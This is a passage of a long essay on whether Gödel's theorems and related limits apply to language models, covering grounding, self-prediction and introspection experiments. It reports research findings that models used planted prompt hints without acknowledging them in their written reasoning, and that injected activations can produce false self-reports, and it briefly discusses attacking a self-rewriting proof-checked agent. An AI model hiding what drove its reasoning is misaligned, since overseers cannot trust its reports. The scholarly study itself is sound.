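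*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers self-trust for a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes in arguments about an uncertain quantity and outputs a best guess. Suppose the estimator is given an argument that there exists an argument that X is large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X without seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem generally prevents a proof system from taking the equivalent step, but the paper finds it plausible that an estimator could, because an estimator's conclusions are provisional. For example, ZFC proves that for any finite set of its axioms there is a proof in ZFC that those axioms are consistent. An estimator could treat this as evidence that ZFC as a whole is consistent, and withdraw the estimate if anyone derived a contradiction. This kind of self-trust remains conjectural, as nobody has yet built an estimator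 that meets the paper's requirements.

### Whether a language model counts as a formal theory

Several recent papers apply the incompleteness theorems to language models, although these models are not built from axioms and rules of inference. In a very short argument in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) reason that language models compute only computable functions, and so are subject to the undecidability and incompleteness results that constrain all sufficiently complex formal systems.

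Undecidability does limit language models, because they are programs, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. But Gödel's theorems are about theories, and a program need not be one. A pocket calculator, for example, is also limited to computable functions, but Gödel's theorems don't apply to it because it doesn't prove anything.

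*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) does much more to close this gap. Buono claims that every coherent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" fails to produce at least one theorem about its own limits. An appendix turns a language model into such a system by fixing the weights and assuming that the model always chooses its most probable next token. Each possible text then has exactly one continuation, so the model becomes an enormous table of rules that replace a text with the same text plus one token. The system's "theorems" are the texts it can reach from its prompts.

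The first difficulty is that a model can produce a text without asserting it, as when someone asks it to repeat a sentence or write both sides of a debate. If every output counts as a theorem, a model "proves" whatever it can be induced to copy, including the sentence it supposedly cannot produce.

The table is also finite, since Buono gives the model a fixed vocabulary (32,000 to 200,000 tokens in current models) and a maximum length of text. PA proves 0 = 0, 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and so on forever, and a finite table cannot contain all of these. Buono argues that any system used in practice handles arithmetic "as a matter of course". But the theorems require a theory that proves general statements about numbers and about its own proofs, which is much more than doing sums.

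Buono also defines derivability as something a program can always decide. This holds for a finite table, since one could in principle run the model on every prompt, but not for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic for Gödel's argument. If derivability in such a theory were decidable and G were unprovable, G's unprovability could be proved in the theory by calculation, which would prove G. The theorem's conditions, as stated, are therefore incompatible. Buono mentions that the standard Gödelian argument is also available. Using it would repair the theorem, but the repaired version would not apply to the finite table.

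Sampling makes the theorems harder to apply to chatbots. Most chatbots choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and the usual formula gives every token a probability above zero. If a theorem is anything the model could possibly output, then every text of permitted length is a theorem, including contradictions. If we count only claims to which the model gives a probability above one half, the set does not obey the rules of inference. A model may coherently give 60% to "the bill passes", 60% to "the minister resigns" and only 30% to both happening, so the set would contain each claim but not their conjunction.

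### Consistency and self-description

The theorems apply only to consistent theories, and the evidence in the first section suggests that language models are not consistent. Buono concedes that a model may contradict itself from one prompt to another, and so applies the theorem to a single run, in which the fixed choice of tokens completely determines the output. But a fully determined text can still contain a contradiction. A model that always responds to some prompt with "the bill passed, and the bill did not pass" is predictable but inconsistent.

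Buono replies that an inconsistent system is even worse off, since a contradiction implies every statement. That is true of a theory closed under classical logic, but a model that gives 60% to both "passes" and "fails" does not therefore assert unrelated falsehoods, such as that Paris is in Spain. Its inconsistency does only local harm, such as losing money to someone who sells it bets on both outcomes, and more training or a better prompt may reduce that harm.

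The remaining condition is that the system can express its own derivability. Here too Buono's appendix is more careful than the main text. The rules that a language model follows are spread across its weights, and the model has no explicit list of them to reason about. Buono says it is likely that practical models fail this condition, in which case the theorem does not apply to them directly. A closing remark in the same appendix nevertheless calls the result a "direct corollary" for any large language model with finite parameters and text output, a description that mentions neither consistency nor expressiveness. (Programs can contain complete descriptions of themselves, as the next section explains, so the failure is a fact about how we build language models and not about programs in general.)

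Even if a system met every condition, Buono's informal conclusion that it could not originate the theorem stating its own limits would be too strong. PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its own consistency" by formalizing the argument given in the previous section. So PA can derive an exact statement of this limit, but only in conditional form.

Buono's example is a pair of rules for addition, which reduce 0 + x to x and move the "next number" symbol outside the brackets. Given two unknown numbers a and b, these rules cannot turn a + b into b + a, although the two are always equal. They fail because they lack induction. Peano arithmetic, which has induction, proves that the order of addition makes no difference. There are also truths that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but we can't infer that a system cannot settle a particular question just because there are some it cannot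 settle.

### Grounding and prediction

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, applies similar methods to outside input and concludes that the meaning of a system's symbols must come from an external process that cannot be reduced to any algorithm. Liu calls a symbol groundable if tracing its definition back through the symbols that define it eventually leads to one whose meaning comes from experience. Assuming that the system contains PA, Liu constructs a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not groundable in the system's present stock of experience", and argues that the system must prove it and that it must be true.

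The argument fails at its first case. Liu says that if the sentence is groundable, the system proves its negation, which contradicts the system's consistency. But a system that proves a sentence's negation is inconsistent only if it also proves the sentence. An English equivalent is "This sentence contains no word that anyone learned from experience." It is false, because people learned "word" and "sentence" from experience, and no paradox follows. Groundability in Liu's sense is a property that a program can check by tracing definitions, and it does not behave like truth or provability.

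Liu's later theorems rely on this one. In the last of them, Liu claims that no fixed algorithm could manage the process of adding new meanings, because fixed rules determine the combined system's whole future. But fixed rules don't determine that future if the algorithm receives observations. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but what it does tomorrow depends on tomorrow's weather. Liu's point that a system cannot deduce the content of an experience it has not had holds without relying on Gödel. It is a reason to seek fresh input on questions about the world, but it has no bearing on whether a system can make its existing answers coherent.

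*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines incompleteness with chaos. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict it. If errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each day and a forecaster can tolerate an error a million times the original, the limit is the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8 days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 days. Ganguly argues that no agent can compute its own prediction limit for every chaotic environment, because this would require settling questions like whether an arbitrary program stops.

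The claim is about a method that works in every case. An agent may still be able to find its limit in a particular case, just as the formula above gives the limit for a known rate of growth. The paper assumes that the agent's reasoning forms a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and it claims no new incompleteness result. Ganguly suggests that errors in a language model's long chains of reasoning may accumulate in a similar way, but calls this interpretation "illustrative rather than empirical". The paper's conclusion that self-verification "inevitably" degrades is a much stronger claim.

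### An impossibility result that does not rely on Gödel

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a more modest impossibility argument about language models. Karpowicz treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. If all of them compete over a fact they share, no way of combining their bids can simultaneously be truthful, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. Without this competition, these requirements need not conflict.

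In a second version, Karpowicz examines a toy transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It continues "The quick brown" with "fox", to which it gives a probability of 31.6%. Karpowicz divides the network into four channels whose contributions add up to the final scores, calculates a loss for each from the probability it alone would have given the correct word, and subtracts the loss of the combined answer. The difference is 5.563, and the proof shows that it is always above zero. Karpowicz interprets this cautiously. Merging two channels changes the difference without changing the model's output, and "fox" is the right answer. The difference comes from this way of dividing the network and scoring its parts, and it does not show that an answer is false or unsupported.

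Karpowicz calls the resemblance to Gödel a "historical analogy for orientation" and denies that the results are corollaries of the incompleteness theorems or have the same scope. Karpowicz also describes an earlier paper in which Banerjee and colleagues invoked Gödel to argue that a language model cannot verify its responses because its training data are incomplete. This looks like the confusion Franzén warned about between the everyday and technical senses of "incomplete", because training data are incomplete only in the everyday sense that they leave out facts. Missing facts are a good reason to expect errors, but a search engine can often supply them, whereas it cannot supply a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

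### Models that write formal proofs

The case for applying the theorems is stronger for language models that work with a proof checker. Buono describes a model that writes proofs for Lean or Coq, programs in which mathematicians state theorems and a small trusted component, the kernel, verifies every step of the proofs. If the combined system accepts only what the kernel verifies, it has a definite set of theorems, and the kernel's rules contain far more arithmetic than Gödel's argument needs. If the rules are consistent, the system cannot prove that they are. This holds even though the model is a neural network, samples its tokens at random, and contradicts itself in conversation, because the kernel discards everything that isn't a valid proof.

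More training won't remove this limit, because a better model only finds more of the proofs that exist. Buono's claim that retraining the model creates a new blind spot is true only of the theorems that the model fails to find. The consistency of the kernel's rules is unprovable both before and after retraining.

Such a system becomes the agent A of this section if its developers also let it rewrite itself whenever the kernel accepts a proof that the new version is safe. It can approve a particular change by proving it safe, but it cannot prove that everything its kernel accepts is true.

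The limit is still narrower than Buono suggests in warning that an attacker could exploit it by finding a statement the system cannot prove. If a statement has no proof, the kernel never approves one, so the system fails to certify something true but does not certify anything false. An attacker might waste the system's time or make it reject a safe program. To make it accept an unsafe program, the attacker would need a bug in the kernel, an inconsistency in its rules or a badly chosen definition of safety.

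The limit also does not prevent the system from proving that other theories are consistent. Lean's rules are much stronger than PA, so a model can use Lean to prove that PA is consistent. The model can also argue in ordinary prose that Lean's rules are consistent. That argument would not be a proof in Lean, and readers would have to judge it as they would a mathematician's argument.

### The same limit in people

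If these arguments limit machines, they limit people too. Buono accepts this objection as essentially correct, since human brains are finite, and says the appendix is not meant to show that language models are specially limited. But this concession causes trouble for the paper's argument that if consciousness requires the ability to recognise one's own structural limits unaided, no finite system is fully conscious. By the same reasoning, no human is fully conscious either.

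The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people have an advantage over machines, because for any consistent theory of the right kind, a person can see that its Gödel sentence G is true, although the theory does not prove it. But the person sees this by assuming that the theory is consistent, and the theory itself proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". The person's advantage therefore depends on knowing that the theory is consistent, which is easy for a simple theory and hard for one like ZFC.

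The reasons for doubting that the theorems apply to a chatbot apply equally to a person in conversation. People contradict themselves, do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and have no list of the rules by which they think. The theorems apply to both when they are restricted to what a fixed theory proves. If ZFC is consistent, a mathematician working strictly within it cannot prove that it is, and neither can a language model whose proofs must pass a ZFC checker.

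## What a system can know about itself

Neither people nor language models have a complete list of the rules they follow, but such a list is logically possible, because a program can contain a complete description of itself. A program with such a description may still be unable to predict what it will do, and a system that correctly predicts its own answer may not know whether the answer is right. People who argue that no system can know itself from within often treat describing itself, predicting its answers and knowing whether they are right as a single ability.

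### Programs that contain their own text

At first it seems that no program could contain its own full text, since the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on without end. This line of Python, a common programming language, avoids the regress:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is a template, called c, in which %r marks a gap for quoted text and %% stands for a single % sign. The final instruction fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the line above, character for character. The program stores only the template and rebuilds everything else from it.

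*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares such programs to the self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed in the late 1940s. His machine carries a description of itself on a tape. It builds whatever the tape describes, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with any other text. Let f be a procedure that turns every program text into another program text. The theorem says that some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. The proof is short:

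1. For any program x, let s(x) be the text of a program that runs x on x's own text and then runs whatever program comes out.
2. A computer can write s(x) when given x, so there is a program m that takes x and outputs f(s(x)).
3. Let e be s(m). Running e means running m on its own text, which gives f(s(m)), and then running the result. But f(s(m)) is f(e), so e behaves as f(e) does.

If f turns x into a program that prints x, then e prints itself. If f turns x into a program that simulates the first thousand steps of x, then e simulates its own first thousand steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Nigel Cutland called this self-simulating program "introspection". Gödel's sentence G is constructed in much the same way.

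A program doesn't need new input to access its own code. A language model is a program too, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its weights are far too large to fit in a prompt. A developer could give the model a tool that reads the file that stores its weights. Whether the tool's output would count as outside input depends on whether we treat the file as part of the system.

### Predicting one's own actions

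Imagine a machine that must print a forecast of whether its lamp will be on or off, and then sets the lamp to the opposite. The forecast is always wrong, even if the machine has the full text of its own program and unlimited time. An observer who knows how the machine works can predict the lamp's state by reading the forecast and reversing it.

A different forecaster would not help if the machine could consult it. For any forecaster, Kleene's theorem lets us write a program that gives its own text to the forecaster, waits for the forecast and does the opposite. Every forecaster that always gives an answer is therefore wrong about at least one program. Turing's proof about whether programs stop works in essentially the same way.

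The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics, where the present fixes the future, no calculating machine could fully predict itself. One of his reasons was that the machine's state changes while it works out its own description, so the description is always out of date. Donald MacKay applied a related argument to human choices in 1960. Suppose a neuroscientist works out from the state of your brain that you will order tea. The neuroscientist may well be right, but the calculation is about a brain that has not heard the prediction. If you hear it and believe it, your brain enters a state the calculation did not cover. MacKay concluded that even if your brain is fully predictable to others, you would never be mistaken to reject a prediction of your choice.

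Whether a correct forecast exists depends on how the system reacts to it. Suppose the lamp machine forecasts a probability that the lamp will be on, and then turns it on with a probability of one minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% makes the real probability 70%, so it is wrong, but a forecast of 50% is correct. (In the previous section, P(G) had to be exactly ½ for a similar reason.) In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used this idea to show that a published forecast, such as an election poll, can be correct even though people react to it. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct. The original lamp machine has no correct forecast because its reaction jumps from one extreme to the other.

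Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that a measuring device cannot distinguish all the present states of a larger system that contains it. This limit does not depend on the system reacting to a forecast. If a machine has ten switches and uses three of them to record the state of all ten, it has 1,024 possible states but only eight possible records, so many states must share a record. Even if nine switches are used for the record, each record corresponds to two states on average. A separate device with ten switches of its own could tell all the states apart. Kleene's theorem is consistent with this because it gives a program access to its own fixed text, not to a full record of its changing memory.

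A system therefore needs an outsider to know its own present state completely. But it seldom needs complete knowledge to become coherent, since a fault like 60/60 shows up in just two outputs. The lamp machine can stop contradicting itself by making no forecast, or by no longer doing the opposite of what it forecasts.

### Whether what seems right is right

Suppose a system predicts that it will answer 418 when asked for 17 × 24, and it does. Its prediction was correct, but did not reveal that the right answer is 408. Ludwig Wittgenstein's private language argument is more radical, since it suggests that a completely isolated system could not even make a mistake.

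In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" on every day he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward signs, and he cannot define "S" in other words, so he tries to give "S" a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. When he later has a sensation and writes "S" again, he has only his impression that it is the same one, and nothing to check that impression against. In that case, Wittgenstein says, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and it makes no sense to speak of being right.

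The diarist might reply that he can check the new sensation against his memory of the old one. Section 265 compares this kind of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The copies agree because they came off the same press. (Sampling the same model's answer many times carries a similar risk, which a later section examines.)

Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein extends the problem to every rule. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their past answers fit both operations. Their dispositions don't settle the question either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and knowing what someone would say doesn't tell us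 which answers would be mistakes. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the person alone decides what they meant. On this view, we call someone's answers right or wrong by comparing them with those of a community, so we can't do this for a person considered in isolation. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein meant this, but the argument is important whether or not he did.

Kripke's problem applies to language models. Suppose a model answers 418 to a multiplication problem with a different product. Even if the model's weights fully determine its response to every prompt, nothing in them determines whether 418 is a failed multiplication or the correct result of some other operation. We call it a mistake because developers and users want multiplication.

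Appealing to a community does not obviously solve the problem. A community has also done only finitely many sums, and those sums fit infinitely many rules. If agreement among many people can set a standard, we need a reason why agreement among one person's judgments on many occasions cannot.

Donald Davidson thought that belief requires both another person and a shared world, for a reason he called triangulation. When a child says "table", the causes include the table, the light reflected from it and the pattern on the child's retina. Davidson argued that the word is about the table because a second person sees the same table and responds to the child's response. The table is where their lines of sight meet. If they respond differently, each can form the idea that one of them is wrong, and Davidson thought that belief depends on having this idea of error.

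A solitary creature can also perceive an object in two ways, for example by sight and touch, and the results may conflict. Davidson would reply that such a creature may change its behaviour without having the idea of a false belief. His argument needs the claim that only communication can supply this idea, and in "Rational Animals" (1982) he admitted that he did not know how to show this.

In 1954 A. J. Ayer objected to Wittgenstein's argument on the grounds that every check ends in something one simply recognises. A traveller who doubts his memory of a train's departure time can look at the timetable, but must then trust himself to read the figures correctly. If Wittgenstein's diarist may never rely on a recognition he hasn't checked, the traveller may not rely on his reading of the timetable either.

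The diarist can also check an entry without consulting the same memory twice. Suppose another sensation, T, has usually followed S within an hour, and he records T in a separate book without looking at the diary. If he writes "S" and no T follows, the pattern may have broken, or he may have misidentified S. One failure is weak evidence, but if all the failures are on days when he was tired, he has some reason to correct the entries he made on those days.

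A system can check its arithmetic in this way too. To test a multiplication, add the digits of each number until one digit remains. For 17 and 24 this gives 8 and 6, whose product is 48, which reduces to 12 and then 3. The correct answer must also reduce to 3. 408 does, but 418 reduces to 13 and then 4, so it must be wrong. The check would also accept 417, which is wrong, but it rejects most wrong answers and doesn't require an answer key. Unlike a second copy of the newspaper, it uses different steps from the original, so it can be right when the multiplication is wrong.

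Kripke's sceptical question about how a system knows what it means by "digit" or "add" applies equally to a pupil whose teacher says "wrong", so it is not a special problem for isolated systems. A system that already has rules to apply can use independent internal checks to find that something which seemed right is wrong. A trained model got those rules from human text, which is past input. Past input is enough to satisfy Davidson's argument, since a castaway who learned to speak before the shipwreck can still be wrong about things and know it.

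### Whether there is anything to cohere

Some people use "grounding" to mean something more basic than a source of corrections. They think words have no content without contact with the world. If they are right, an ungrounded system's sentences don't express beliefs, so there is nothing in them that could be coherent or incoherent.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He gave the example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols the learner doesn't understand. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, an exchange with a chatbot, Harnad refers to a more exact version of the idea, the smallest set of words a learner must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big",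 the learner must get the meaning of one of them from somewhere else. A learner who already knows at least one word in every such circle can learn all the other words from their definitions.

Harnad thinks that the meanings of these first words must come from the senses and from action, as when a child learns to sort cats from other animals. He therefore believes that a machine could understand language only if it had a robot's body and could deal with the things its words refer to as flexibly as people do. He sees language models as tools like dictionaries, which have meaning only for users who are already grounded.

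Even if Harnad is right, a system can detect some contradictions without knowing what its symbols mean. "P and not P" is a contradiction whatever P means, and a program can check a proof in Peano arithmetic by the shapes of the symbols alone. Other conflicts depend on meaning. The shapes of "the bill passed" and "the bill died in committee" don't show that the two exclude each other. A model can learn from text that people treat them as exclusive, though whether this amounts to understanding them is disputed. But a bettor who knows what the sentences mean could make money by betting against a model that gives each a 60% probability.

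In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about things in the world. They call this reference and consider it the central kind of grounding among several they distinguish. They draw on theories in which a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. Text carries information about the world because its writers were in contact with the world. Training can then select internal states that track this information, most clearly when human feedback rewards true answers. They conclude that some language models plausibly meet the conditions for reference, and that cameras or bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

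People also rely on other speakers to fix what some of their words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms by "elm" because other speakers could tell them apart. A defender of Harnad can answer that Putnam had at least seen trees, while a model trained only on text has never seen anything.

This disagreement is about what must be in a system's history. If Mollo and Millière are right, a trained model's states already refer to things, and would still do so during a task that brought in no new information. Harnad's view implies that adding text to the prompt would not ground the model. Neither view implies that a chatbot needs a search engine or an answer key to give its sentences a subject they can be coherent about.

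### Experiments on self-access

A model might have information about itself that outsiders lack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model, when asked suitable questions, can draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. If the hypothesis is true, a model has a better starting point than an outsider for keeping its self-description in line with its behaviour.

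In an early test, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response to this prompt?" and checked each prediction by running the model on the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap.

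Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes such predictions by beginning to compute its answer internally and then identifying the property in question. If so, it needs no description of its weights, because the same weights produce both the answer and the prediction. This would also explain why the models failed on long answers. They predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write no better than always guessing the most common result would. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

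Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama might arise because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including near-twins, models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability and asked the model which was better English. A model's stated judgments matched its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgments matched the other's probabilities, but a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. They did no fine-tuning, so their result is compatible with Binder's, whose models also predicted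 themselves poorly before fine-tuning.

Another study by Song and other collaborators shows how a model can report correctly on itself from evidence that others can also see. In the study, models reported their temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of tokens is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), a model that had written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a "factual" sentence generally reported a low one, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature equally well.

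To rule out such clues, researchers can change a model's internal state without changing its text. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models as they responded to prompts about words such as "dust". Lindsey subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern for that concept, then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

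With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It did so before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When the model failed to detect an injection, the concept sometimes still appeared in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

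Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as though the model had written it. When asked, the model described it as an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations for the preceding text, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that its reports depended partly on its earlier activations, which are a kind of memory. It also shows that altering the memory can produce a false report, and that the model, much like Wittgenstein's diarist, cannot detect the alteration from the memory alone.

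Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success on Lindsey's main task shows that a model is aware of its own activations. In that task, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also reported many of the new prompts as injected thoughts. Even with a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have been detecting oddity in general. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original task cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

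Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) later measured how hard it is to detect such a disturbance in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

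The information was therefore in the activations long before the model could report it. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A large disturbance evidently leaves an easily read trace, so a model that reports it correctly need not have wider access to its own workings. The model's score also depended heavily on where the disturbance entered. When it entered at a slightly later layer, the released model answered only 37.7% correctly. However, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents what it describes as indirect evidence that models do not translate the disturbance directly into an answer.

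Aoki and colleagues asked whether models can control their internal states as well as report them. They told a model to repeat a fixed sentence and maximise a score, but didn't tell it that the score came from a probe of its activations. One such probe measured how positive the activations were. Over 50 rounds, the measured positivity rose whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the feedback had some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. Lindsey had found that models could "think about" a word while writing an unrelated sentence, but the prompt in that experiment named the word.

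The clearest case of self-knowledge that nobody trained directly comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. "Gregor Samsa" might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The weights on each feature were random, so the model could not guess them by common sense, and the training examples showed only the choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights.

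Partway through training, the model's choices already matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones implied by its choices. After further training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model's self-description came to match its behaviour without being corrected. Atkinson and colleagues also found that in models with accurate reports, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting, which suggests that the reports came from the preferences themselves and were not lucky guesses. The effect may need a large model. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices well, but their stated weights ended up somewhat negatively correlated with the ones implied by their choices.

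The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. It also notes that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning. Similarly, in experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

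### Whether lasting self-improvement needs introspection

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep improving itself only if it has introspection in Cutland's sense. They describe a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and rewrites the text to raise the score. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem. It outputs a new program, which can do the same.

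They prove that a program of this kind can reach any program text through a series of rewrites. They also prove a partial converse, that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of itself and something to read the description. After reviewing experiments like those above, they conclude that current language models show only "quasi-introspection" and that nobody has shown that any model meets the full standard. An agent built around a language model may be able to rewrite the code surrounding the model, but usually not the model itself.

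A computer stores each of a model's weights as a fixed string of bits, which it can copy exactly. This is a strong objection to the argument that models fall short because a description made of numerical weights can only be approximate, with errors that build up from one round to the next. Getting access to the weights is a more serious obstacle, and so is working out which of many billions of them to change.

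The conjecture also goes well beyond the theorems, which concern a program's ability to change everything, not whether it improves. A program that can reach every text can also reach worse ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the scoring and rewriting procedures, and they prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

A system may not need to be able to change every part of itself to keep improving. For example, a program could search for proofs in arithmetic and store each theorem it proves for use in later proofs. It would have no description of itself and its search procedure would never change, but it could keep finding harder proofs until it ran out of memory. A defender of the conjecture can say that this isn't the right kind of improvement, because the search procedure stays the same. But if self-improvement requires the ability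 to change every part of oneself, the conjecture becomes true almost by definition.

Living things fit the theorems better than the conjecture. A bacterium carries a description of itself in its DNA and the machinery to read it, much like von Neumann's machine, and its ancestors adapted to new conditions for billions of years. Its lineage improves because some descendants survive and others do not, which is a form of outside input, rather than because any bacterium simulates itself and scores the result.

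As evidence, Zhang and colleagues point out that language models that revise their own work tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and that the most successful self-rewriting agents rely on external benchmarks. Poor introspection could explain this, but so could poor scoring. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give several systems the same scoring procedure and vary only how much access each has to itself. A program that simulates itself can predict that it will answer 418, but the scoring procedure has to detect that 418 is wrong. If the procedure scores 418 above the correct answer, 408, even perfect self-simulation will only make the program give the wrong answer more reliably.

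## Removing inconsistency from the inside

A model may detect that it gave a product as 418 in one conversation and 408 in another, even if it cannot determine whether 418 is correct. When the conflicting answers are probabilities, a system can sometimes make them consistent without finding out which was wrong. The 60/60 forecast about the bill is the simplest example.

### A certain loss and a certain gain

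In the opening example, a model that treated its 60% probabilities as fair prices paid $1.20 for two tickets that were together worth exactly $1. If both probabilities were 40%, it would lose by selling the tickets for 80 cents and paying out $1. By de Finetti's theorem, only coherent probabilities rule out a guaranteed loss.

A forecaster could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but the fault would remain, because the model would still value the same dollar at $1 under one description and $1.20 under another. A better objection is that the argument adds up the prices of separate bets, and someone who would pay $5 for an umbrella may not pay $10 for two. Adding prices is reasonable for small sums of money, but it relies on an assumption about what the forecaster wants, not what it believes.

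In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended coherence on grounds of accuracy alone. Suppose we penalise each probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If the bill passes, the penalty for the 60/60 forecast is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the bill fails, the two terms swap and the total is the same. The penalty for a 50/50 forecast is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The model can therefore calculate before the vote that 50/50 is more accurate.

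To see why, we can plot each forecast as a point in a square, with the probability of passing along one side and the probability of failing along the other. The two possible results are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal between them. Moving the 60/60 forecast to the nearest point on that diagonal, 50/50, brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the penalty falls by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

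Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that the same holds for any finite list of events. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome. No other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome.

Predd and colleagues extended de Finetti's result from squared error to every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their real probability. Someone whose real probability is 0.6 expects a squared penalty of 0.24 for reporting it and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, reporting 0.65 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so forecasters do better by exaggerating. That rule also gives no reason to repair 60/60, because 60/60 and 50/50 both have a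 total distance of 1. Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the same kind of result under much weaker conditions.

### What the repair leaves open

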